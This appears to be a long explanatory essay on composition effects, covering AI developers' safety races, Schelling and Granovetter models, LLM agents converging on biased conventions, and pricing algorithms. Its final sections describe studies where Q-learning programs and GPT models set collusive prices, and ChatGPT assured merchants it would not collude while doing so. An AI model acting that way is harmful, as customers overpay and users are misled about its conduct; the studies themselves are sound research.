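Boudon often explained composition effects with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In the usual story, two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed. Two AI companies could face the same problem when they decide whether to spend another month on testing. Suppose their profits, after the expected cost of accidents, are as follows:

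| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B tests, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A earns 1 by releasing and nothing by testing. A therefore earns more by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. Showing them this table would not change the result, because each company's choice is already the best reply to the other's.

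Higgins objects that Boudon applied a two-person dilemma to situations involving many people. When there are only two companies, each can see what the other does and respond next time, which may make restraint worthwhile. No company can respond separately to each of the others if there are thousands of them.

Dilemmas among many people come in two main forms. In one, people share something, such as a fishery, and each person's use leaves less for the others. In the other, they all benefit from something that few of them want to contribute to. Published research on AI safety is an example of the second form, since a developer can use a rival's findings without contributing any. Higgins argues that such problems depend on norms and shared values, which Boudon's two-person model leaves out.

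Some apparent dilemmas are less severe. Suppose that customers reward a safe industry, so that each company earns 5 instead of 3 when both test. A company that expects its rival to test then prefers to test too, because it would earn 5 by testing and only 4 by releasing. But if it expects its rival to release, it still prefers to release. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies want the careful outcome, but they lack confidence in each other. It therefore matters a great deal which of the two games real developers are playing.

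### A model of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a race to build a very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability, which it does not choose, and selects a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is

capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A final number, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. At 0 the team is just as happy for the rival to win as to win itself, and at 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

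In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capability and enmity is 1. The weaker team gains nothing from caution unless it wins, so it is willing to cut its safety to zero. The stronger team can then win only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead, an enmity of 0.5 would raise the safety level to 0.6, because the weaker team would no longer take such extreme risks to win.

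Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams with less information. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capability varies from 0 to 4 | Capability varies from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither team's capability** | 0% | 50% |
| **Only its own** | 8% | 67% |
| **Both teams' capability** | 23% | 67% |

More information about rivals can make an AI race more dangerous. When capability varies widely, a team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to cut safety. The gap between the teams is probably too large for the cut to change the winner, but the cut would certainly make the team's own AI more dangerous if it won. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. If both teams can also see that the race is close, the leader has to take it as well.

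Knowing more does not always raise the risk. In the right-hand column, learning the rival's capability makes no difference when a team already knows its own. If the enmity there were 0.5, learning it would reduce the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. The risk also depends on the number of teams. When capability ranges from 0 to 4 and no team knows its own capability or any rival's, the risk is zero for two teams but 50 per cent for eight.

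The model describes a single race with one winner and one chance of disaster. Real developers release many AI systems, and a minor accident can teach them to be more careful before a major one occurs. They can also negotiate, hire one another's staff and answer to governments. The model's numbers therefore can't be used to estimate the actual level of risk. Its reasoning is still useful because it shows that a competitor's caution depends on how far ahead it is and how much it fears the other side winning.

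### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Several developers have said publicly that their precautions may depend on their competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles risks of severe harm. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks really were different, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

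Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a similar clause since 2024 and kept it in the 2025 versions. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would then add little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that whether the company adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

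Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Its new policy separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic would consider delaying development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that commitments by a single company made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

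This partly fits the race model, in which only a team with a lead can be careful without falling behind. But the clauses from 2025 apply when a rival has weak safeguards, whereas the teams in the model react to a rival's capability. The clauses also rest on the argument that one more risky system would add little danger, not on a need to win. A company that would keep strong safeguards if others did is behaving as if it were in an assurance game, where information about rivals' safeguards can reassure each company that its own caution will not be wasted. Reports about a rival's safety tests could therefore reduce risk even if reports about its latest capabilities increase it.

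Conditional policies can raise the overall risk when several developers act on them at once. Suppose one careless release creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and five other developers each calculate that loosening their own safeguards would add only one percentage point. Each is right about its own contribution, but if all five go ahead, the risk rises to about 15 per cent. The shoppers' reasoning about inflation has the same flaw. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this, but only if the company considers how others will respond to its decision as well as the effect of its own model.

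There is still a case for clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if its rivals lack them. A developer that kept costly safeguards after its rivals dropped them might lose its customers, and with them its influence over industry standards. An honest conditional promise is also more informative than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure. Its value depends on who decides whether the condition has been met, because a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding its rivals careless.

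### Productive scientists and narrower science

The use of AI in science provides evidence of a composition effect that involves no race to cut safety. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained a language model to recognise research that used AI, from early machine learning to recent generative models. The model scored 0.875 when checked against the judgements of human experts, on a scale where 1 means no errors.

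Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics that scientists collectively studied, and a 22 per cent reduction in their engagement with one another's work. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a shift towards subjects with plentiful data, where AI tools work best.

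Science can become narrower without any scientist wanting it to. A biologist who chooses a problem with a large public dataset can expect to finish sooner and publish more. If many others choose the same way, problems with little data lose researchers. A single biologist who chose one of those problems instead would change almost nothing and might damage her own career. In Boudon's table, this is a case where individuals achieve their aims but the collective result is bad.

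The individual benefits are less certain than they appear. Scientists who adopt AI may already have more money, larger teams or greater ambition, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference in output. The reduction in topics is small, and it depends on a measure that uses papers' wording to estimate how far apart they are. The method also couldn't detect AI use that wasn't mentioned in the text the language model processed. Most of the papers predate AI agents that can carry out much of a research project. Such agents could make neglected problems easier to study, or they could lead even more people to use the same datasets.

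This narrowing is also not clearly a harm. Concentrating on a few subjects may produce faster progress there, and some of the abandoned topics may not have been worth pursuing. But scientists could neglect an important problem merely because it lacks data. Comparing how many valuable discoveries come from crowded and neglected subjects would test for this better than counting topics.

### Whether people are as rational as Boudon assumed

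Boudon's explanations usually begin with people who have a goal and good reasons for what they do. Cristiano points out that Boudon's examples tend to involve unusual decisions with fairly clear gains and losses, such as whether to join a strike, where to live or how long to stay at school. They leave out routine conduct, although a single result may combine some people's careful calculations with other people's habits.

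The experiments on relative frustration lend this objection some support, because the number of people who competed did not match the model's predictions. According to *Raymond Boudon* (2014), a review of his work, Boudon himself moved away from strict calculation towards a looser idea of rationality, in which people act for reasons that make sense to them. Manzo concludes that Boudon identified real weaknesses in the narrower idea but never showed that reasons are the main cause of every choice and belief.

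Composition effects can occur even when people don't reason about their choices. A shopper who buys early out of habit adds as much to demand as one who has studied the inflation figures. Rationality matters more for predicting the size of the effect and choosing a remedy. If applicants send a hundred AI-written letters because they have calculated that it is worth doing, a small fee per application would probably stop many of them. If they do it because a website has a button that applies for every job at once, removing the button might work better.

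Favre accepts that Boudon's method is useful, but argues that it is insufficient because it ignores how the structure of a situation came about and what dispositions people bring to it. The model of relative frustration takes the number of prizes as given, although an employer decided how many people to hire. The race model takes enmity as given, although political leaders can increase it. In science, universities and funders decide how much a long list of publications is worth. A harm that looks like the sum of many small choices may therefore depend on a few large ones that somebody made earlier and could change.

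Boudon's models also mostly leave out who interacts with whom. Lucas Sage, another contributor to Manzo's volume, notes that people in these models affect one another because good jobs or prizes are scarce, so each competitor reduces everyone else's chances. Perverse effects can also occur without scarcity. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, some arrangements would satisfy everybody, but people respond only to their immediate neighbours and end up far from any such arrangement.

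## How mild preferences produce extreme collective results

People who would be content in a mixed neighbourhood can still end up in a divided city. Thomas Schelling showed this in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) with a model simple enough to run by hand.

### Schelling's board

The residents belong to two groups and live on the squares of a board, some of which are empty. A resident's neighbours are the people on the eight surrounding squares. Residents are content if at least a certain share of their neighbours belong to their own group. Anyone who is not content moves to the nearest empty square where they would be content, and the moves continue until nobody wants to move.

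In the example below, the groups are X and O, and dots mark empty squares. Everyone wants at least a third of their neighbours to be in their own group, so they are willing to be in a clear minority.

| | Start | After three moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | X O · X | X O O · |
| **Row 2** | O X O O | · X O O |
| **Row 3** | X · X · | X X X O |
| **Row 4** | O X · O | · X · O |

Four residents are discontented at the start. The X in the top right corner has two neighbours, both O. Only one neighbour in four would be an X in either of the two nearest empty squares, so this resident moves to the second square of row 3, where four of the seven neighbours are X. The O at the left end of row 2 then has only one O among five neighbours and moves to the gap in the top row. The O in the bottom left corner, who has only X neighbours, moves to the right-hand end of row 3. That satisfies the fourth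 discontented resident, the O in the bottom right corner, who now has an O next door.

Nobody wants to move any more, and a line across the board would separate the two groups. On average, 32 per cent of a resident's neighbours belonged to the resident's own group at the start, and 68 per cent do at the end, about twice what anybody asked for. The starting board was unusually well mixed, but a random arrangement would have averaged only about 45 per cent.

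The residents end up more segregated than their preferences require because every move changes two neighbourhoods. An X who leaves makes the old neighbourhood less attractive to the remaining Xs and the new one less attractive to the Os who live there. Some of those Xs and Os may then move too. The person who moves has no reason to consider these effects.

Schelling also used larger boards, including one of 13 rows and 16 columns. When everyone wanted at least half of their neighbours to be like them, random arrangements turned into large blocks of one group, and residents typically had far more neighbours of their own kind than they wanted. He concluded that there is "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results". Modern versions give similar results. In the one supplied with NetLogo, a program for building such models, residents who want at least 30 per cent of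 their neighbours to be like them typically end up with about 70 per cent.

His 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, includes a version for readers to try with coins on a chessboard. Two kinds of coin start on alternate squares, with the corners empty. Each coin stands for a person who wants more than a third of their neighbours to be like them, and in this pattern everyone is content. The reader then removes 20 of the 60 coins at random, puts five back in random places and moves the discontented ones. The mixed pattern usually gives way to blocks of like coins.

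### What the model shows about real cities

Schelling's model shows that strong segregation can arise even if nobody wants it. An observer who sees a divided city therefore can't tell whether its residents insist on living apart or have only mild preferences, because both can produce the same pattern.

The model also doesn't explain how any particular city became segregated. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook page, calls it extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in the United States. Much of that segregation was deliberate. Property deeds barred sales to Black families, and for decades the federal government steered its mortgage insurance away from Black neighbourhoods. Schelling knew that organisations and income differences also separate people, but he set those causes aside to study the effect of individual choices.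 His model may be more useful for explaining why segregation persists after a government abolishes the rules that created it.

Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare raised a more technical objection in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006). Schelling's residents have a sharp cut-off. Someone who wants a third of their neighbours to be like them is unhappy with 32 per cent but equally happy with 34 or 100, so a small change in a neighbourhood can make many people unhappy at once. In surveys, people's willingness to live somewhere changes more gradually with its racial make-up. When Bruch and Mare gave simulated residents these gradual preferences, they found much less segregation.

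Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy replied in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2009) that smooth preferences can segregate a city at least as strongly as cut-offs. A resident with a cut-off stays once the neighbourhood is acceptable, but one with a smooth preference may still leave for a neighbourhood with slightly more people of the same group. On their account, the amount of chance in people's choices matters more than the shape of their preferences. People sort themselves if they respond reliably to small differences in a neighbourhood's makeup, but much less if they move mainly for jobs, rents or schools.

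Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend showed in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (2007) that segregation can develop even when everybody likes an exactly even mix best. Schelling's conclusion therefore holds without his particular cut-off, but it depends on how closely people's moves follow their preferences, which researchers have to measure in each city.

### Ten developers and a safety test

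Schelling also used his approach to study tipping, in which a neighbourhood changes slowly until it reaches a certain mix and then changes fast. The sociologist Mark Granovetter adapted the approach to other choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must do something before that person does it too. His main example is a crowd that may riot. Joining is safer when many others have joined, since the police can't arrest everybody, but people differ in how much safety they need.

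The same model can describe ten AI developers that all run an expensive safety test. Suppose the first will drop the test whatever the others do, so its threshold is 0. The second will drop it once one other developer has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, whose threshold is 9. The number that have dropped the test after each round is

number with a threshold no higher than the number that had already dropped it

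The first developer drops the test, so the second does too. Once those two have dropped it, the third follows, and after ten rounds nobody runs the test.

If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first developer still drops the test, but nobody else will drop it after only one has, so the other nine keep testing. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Nine of the ten developers are the same in both industries, but newspapers would probably call the first industry reckless and the second responsible apart from one rogue company. Granovetter makes the same point about two nearly identical crowds, one of which riots while the other watches a single person break a window. An outcome is poor evidence of what people intended, because it also depends on how their thresholds are spaced. In the first industry, the tenth developer drops the test only after all its rivals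 have, and may have wanted to keep it more than any of them did.

The effect of changing one developer depends on its place in the sequence:

| Threshold that rises by one | Developers that drop the test |
|---|---|
| **None** | 10 |
| **Second developer's (1 to 2)** | 1 |
| **Sixth developer's (5 to 6)** | 5 |
| **Tenth developer's (9 to 10)** | 9 |

This complicates the one-actor test for structural risk. A slightly more cautious second developer would prevent almost all of the harm, so the risk is not structural by that test, but a more cautious tenth developer would prevent very little. Yet all ten are in the same kind of situation, and an outsider could not tell beforehand which of them mattered most. Outsiders can learn something about the developers' thresholds from their conditional safety policies, but not enough to rank them.

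Granovetter found equally abrupt changes with a more natural distribution of thresholds. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is just under 12.2. If it is slightly larger, nearly everyone riots, even though the average threshold is the same.

Chance also affects the outcome. Suppose that thresholds from 0 to 99 per cent are equally common in a city, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 per cent contain somebody willing to start but nobody willing to go second. More than half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold. The same industry could likewise abandon one safety test and keep another simply because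 of which companies happened to be deciding that month. The risk also grows with repetition. If each occasion has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a cascade, the chance of at least one cascade in ten occasions is about 65 per cent.

People are also influenced more by some members of a crowd than by others. In Granovetter's example, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined. If he counts each friend twice, and 15 of his 20 friends are rioting, the share he perceives is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins. A developer might care more about its closest competitor than about eight smaller ones. When Granovetter simulated such friendships, the most common result in the crowd where everybody had rioted became a single rioter. The crowd with the gap was much more stable and rarely produced more than five or ten rioters.

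Unlike the two-company dilemma, the threshold model allows people to differ and to act one after another. But in this simple form, nobody who has dropped the test can resume it, and thresholds stay fixed even if an accident frightens everybody. Thresholds are also hard to measure. Inferring a company's threshold from the moment it dropped the test only redescribes what happened, so to check the model, researchers would have to ask companies beforehand or observe them in several similar situations.

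### Language models that settle on a word

Two experiments published in 2025 replaced such simple rules with language models. In the first, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), copies of the same model played a naming game. The program picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of the same ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five encounters. Its instructions described a game with one other player and did not mention a group.

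With all four models tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so within about 15 rounds, where a round gives each agent two encounters on average, while Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Nobody had told the agents to agree as a group. The common letter emerged because each agent gained by matching its current partner.

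The groups also favoured some letters over others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and her colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and tested agents that had no memory of earlier encounters. These agents chose the two letters about equally often, but the groups settled on one more often than the other.

The tests of Llama 3.1 show how this happened. An agent that had just matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. Neither habit favoured a particular letter, so choices were still even after one encounter. After two failures, however, agents treated the letters differently. Those that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. By the third encounter agents were choosing M about 56 per cent of the time, which made M more likely to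 succeed, and each success led to more choices of M.

The individual model therefore already had the bias, but only in situations that a test without memory never creates. This is milder than a bias that exists only in groups, because a tester could find it in a single agent by trying every short history, as Flint Ashery and her colleagues did. But with ten letters and five remembered encounters, there are far too many histories to try.

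In the last part of the experiment, once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always gave the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Experiments with people have found a tipping point of about 25 per cent. It took more agents to overturn the favoured letter than the other one, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

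Agents that settle on a harmless letter of the alphabet could settle in the same way on a supplier, a source of news or an assumption about customers. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested pairs of more sensitive words. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible short history, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. When the words were "her" and "his", groups based on two models settled on "her" and groups based on two others settled on "his", although the individual models had nearly identical leanings. In some cases the group reversed the preference of single agents.

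Larger groups produced more extreme results. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent in a small group to 72, then 98 and finally 100 as the group grew. A few lucky matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but in a large one they cancel out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their partners decides it every time. The group size at which this happened varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents with newer models, including GPT-5 mini, and found that the agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed the same or grew slightly in larger groups.

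### Whether the models had read the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave two reasons to doubt that the agents had developed conventions on their own: the program's rules favoured the last letter that had succeeded, which makes agreement likely, and language models have been trained on the scientific literature about such games. They showed the instructions to 14 models and asked what the instructions resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and the best move after a success, which is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published findings.

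In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and her colleagues pointed out that every model they asked assumed it was playing against one opponent. If each agent had repeated its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. The models' training data also doesn't explain why groups preferred M to Q, or why a few agents that kept using a different letter could convert a group that already agreed.

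This answers the criticism for the bias and the tipping points, which were the surprising results, but less well for the conventions themselves. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that researchers have known since the 1990s that rewards for matching produce conventions. It also argues that when a large group settles on the same word in every run, that word does not count as a norm, because the same conditions never lead to a different word.

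The closest thing to a replication is Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), which ran the naming game on 12 smaller models whose weights are free to download. Ten of them formed conventions. In most of these models, it took between 20 and 40 per cent of a group's members to convert the rest, and in others even 40 per cent was not enough, so none came close to the 2 per cent result.

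The results also depended on trivial details. One model, Phi-3, formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same description. A smaller version of Llama 3.1 than the one in the original experiment never formed a convention until Bin Tareaf gave the agents a selfish character, and then always did. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order, and he initially concluded that they were agreeing without real negotiation because they liked the same names. When each agent saw its own order, seven of the eight models he retested still agreed every time but took roughly one and a half to two and a half times as long. Flint Ashery and her colleagues had shuffled the list from the start, which makes their result more convincing on this point.

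### A simulated social network

The second experiment, from *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), was meant to study people. It simulated a social network of 500 users, whose ages, incomes, religions and political views came from a survey of American voters. GPT-4o-mini decided what each user did. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could post about a news story, share someone else's post or follow another account.

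Three familiar problems appeared. About 92 per cent of the links between users joined members of the same political camp. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the shares. More partisan users attracted slightly more attention, but the correlation between partisanship and follower count was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower counts. Repeating the basic simulation with two other language models gave the same broad pattern.

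Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic network did contain a simple one, however. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from accounts they did not. The better evidence is what happened when the researchers replaced the popular posts with the newest ones, which was one of six remedies they tested:

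| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| **Show the newest posts** | Attention much more equal, political separation unchanged, partisan users more prominent |
| **Show less-shared posts** | Attention somewhat more equal, little else changed |
| **Show posts from the other party** | Little change |
| **Show empathetic and reasoned posts** | Slightly less separation, partisan users less prominent, attention more concentrated |
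| **Hide counts of followers and shares** | More following and sharing, little else changed |
| **Hide users' biographies** | Little change |

When users saw the newest posts instead of the algorithm's selection, the most popular user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. The algorithm caused much of this inequality in followers, but not the political separation. Showing empathetic and reasoned posts reduced separation more than any other remedy, but raised the share of links across party lines only from about 8 to 13 per cent. Larooij and Törnberg made each remedy stronger than a real company would, and treat the results as the most one could hope for, which holds only if real users would respond as GPT-4o-mini did.

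The experiment resembles Schelling's, but his was informative because he set the residents' preferences himself and could compare what they wanted with what they got. Here, nobody knows how strongly GPT-4o-mini's characters preferred their own party. If the model portrayed Republicans and Democrats as caricatures who follow only their own side, the separation is just what each user wanted. To check for an effect like Schelling's, the researchers could have offered each character pairs of otherwise similar accounts and measured how often it chose its own party.

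### What simulated agents are evidence of

Larooij and Törnberg, unlike Flint Ashery and her colleagues, treated their agents as substitutes for people. Bin Tareaf's comparisons with human experiments suggest that this is risky. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits them all. People tend to start by giving about half of what they have and give less as the game goes on. Eight of the 11 models he could compare gave about as much as people at the start, but none did at the end. Seven gave more over time, three gave the same and one gave less. This matters because Schelling-like effects develop through repeated interaction. In another game, listing the two possible actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

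Exposure to a topic in training is also a more serious problem when the agents stand in for people. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about echo chambers, so the agents may behave the way commentators say people behave on social media. Törnberg co-wrote both papers, so his criticism can also be made of his own work. He and Larooij acknowledge the risk of bias and present their findings as a starting point for further research.

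One remedy they tested has also been tried on real users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. The change lasted three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which studied who follows whom. The experiment also couldn't show what would happen if everybody switched, and questions like that are a reason to use simulations.

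A reasonable use of simulated people is to choose which ideas to test on real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) takes this approach because experiments on real platforms are expensive and companies increasingly restrict researchers' access. But a poor simulation could lead researchers to reject a good idea before anyone tries it. Simple rules are often better for explaining how an effect arises. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) uses them because a researcher can remove any rule and see what changes. Schelling's model has the same advantage, since anyone can see why its residents move, even though they are much less lifelike than GPT-4o-mini's characters.

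The experiments are better evidence about AI agents, since the agents in them are real language models. It hardly matters here whether the models learned to coordinate from published research, because if a company's purchasing agents all drift towards one supplier, the effect on the other suppliers is the same either way.

Even so, the naming game differs from most work that companies give to agents because it rewards agreement directly, uses copies of a single model and gives them no other task. Agents with access to outside facts might correct one another, and a mixture of models might cancel out some biases or add new ones. The original four models are also several generations old, and their tipping points ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, so their figures can't be carried over to newer models.

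The experiments show that a model can look neutral when tested without memory and still produce a strongly biased group. A company that plans to run 1,000 agents together can check for this by running them in a trial with the instructions, memory and tools they will have at work, and by trying groups of several sizes. It should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the order of a list. If reordering the list changes the group's choice, a single successful trial is weak evidence of how the agents will behave at work.

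## Pricing algorithms and shared models

In the naming game, agents earned points for matching one another. Sellers are supposed to compete for customers, but their pricing programs can still settle on high prices together. Customers then pay about what a cartel would charge, although nobody arranged one. Software can also align decisions more simply, when many employers or banks use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for all of them.

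Fisher (2025) notes that people use "algorithmic collusion" for several things. In one, each seller's program learns by itself to avoid competition. In another, rivals give private data to a shared supplier, whose software recommends prices to all of them. The law treats these cases very differently.

### How a program learns to punish a price cut

A petrol station that cuts its price sells more fuel until the station across the road cuts its price too, and then both earn less. If each owner expects the other to retaliate, both may keep their prices high without speaking. Economists call this tacit collusion.

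Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover it by trial and error. Two programs competed in a simulated market, each choosing one of 15 prices in every round and remembering only the two prices from the round before. That makes 15 × 15, or 225, possible situations. For each price in each situation, the program kept an estimate of all the profit that would follow, which comes to 3,375 numbers. After each round it revised the number it had just relied on:

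new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit, both between 0 and 1. This method is called Q-learning.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and a program estimates that it will earn a total of 100 by leaving its price alone and 101 by undercutting its rival. It undercuts and earns 7 that round, but the rival responds with a low price, and the best estimate for the new situation is only 90. The estimate for undercutting becomes 0.85 × 101 + 0.15 × (7 + 0.95 × 90), or about 99.7, so leaving its price alone now has the higher estimate. The rival can also learn that cutting its own price for a while after being undercut earns more than continuing to lose customers. Both programs get this experience because they choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less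 often.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the profit from ordinary competition and 100 per cent is the profit if one owner controlled both sellers. In their main experiment the programs averaged 85 per cent. High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program may have failed to find a more profitable price. To test for collusion, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In one example, where both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases both programs returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases.

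Programs with no memory, which cannot retaliate, earned little more than the competitive profit. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also failed to keep prices high. Adding sellers made collusion harder but did not end it. Three programs still reached 64 per cent, and four reached 56 per cent.

The weakest point is how long the programs take to learn. With one typical setting, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, or eight years at one round every five minutes. Sellers could train their programs in advance, but the programs had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the figure fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, though it then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time.

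Later studies disagree about how far the finding extends. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews work in which Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude, and finds little evidence that businesses use Q-learning to set prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that the programs' response to a price cut may not be punishment, and concludes that they are easy to fool, so a firm would take a significant risk by leaving one unsupervised. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced programs can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) adds that collusion may increase when sellers use different pricing technology, so it is not reassuring that real competitors rarely have identical programs.

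### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need long training in a market, because its training data already includes a great deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also a program.

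Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit came first. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the version that repeated the importance of profit led to much higher prices and brought profits close to the maximum. In February 2026 the researchers repeated that version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model:

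| | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary competition** | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| **GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more** | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| **GPT-5.2, told again to put profit first** | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| **One owner of both sellers** | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.2 scored about 43 per cent on Calvano and colleagues' scale, which means it still charged too much but gained less from doing so than GPT-4 had under the same instruction.

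To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes and found warnings against starting a price war. They rewound the simulation to earlier rounds, replaced the notes with one of these warnings, and had the model set prices again. The new prices were higher by roughly 5 per cent of the largest profitable margin. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Swapping the notes also erased some of the model's other records, but that alone cannot explain why the two kinds of note had opposite effects.

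Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use the word for any high prices that learning programs reach without anyone designing them to, whereas *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) separates high prices in general from the narrower case in which sellers' behaviour jointly sustains them. Fish and colleagues' evidence for the narrower case is weaker than that from Calvano and colleagues' simulations. When a rival's price fell by a dollar, a model told to put profit first lowered its own by only about 10 cents in the next round, and the version told about undercutting lowered its price by about 2 cents. When the two versions competed against each other, the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more. A merchant might therefore earn more by giving its model a more competitive instruction, at least until the rival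 changes its instructions too.

Customers pay too much under either definition, and the merchants may not know it. ChatGPT answered no when asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who ask this question out of caution, believe the answer, and end up with inflated prices despite acting in good faith. However, the market they studied was very simple, with two sellers, no new entrants and no customers who learn to shop elsewhere.

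### Petrol stations in Germany

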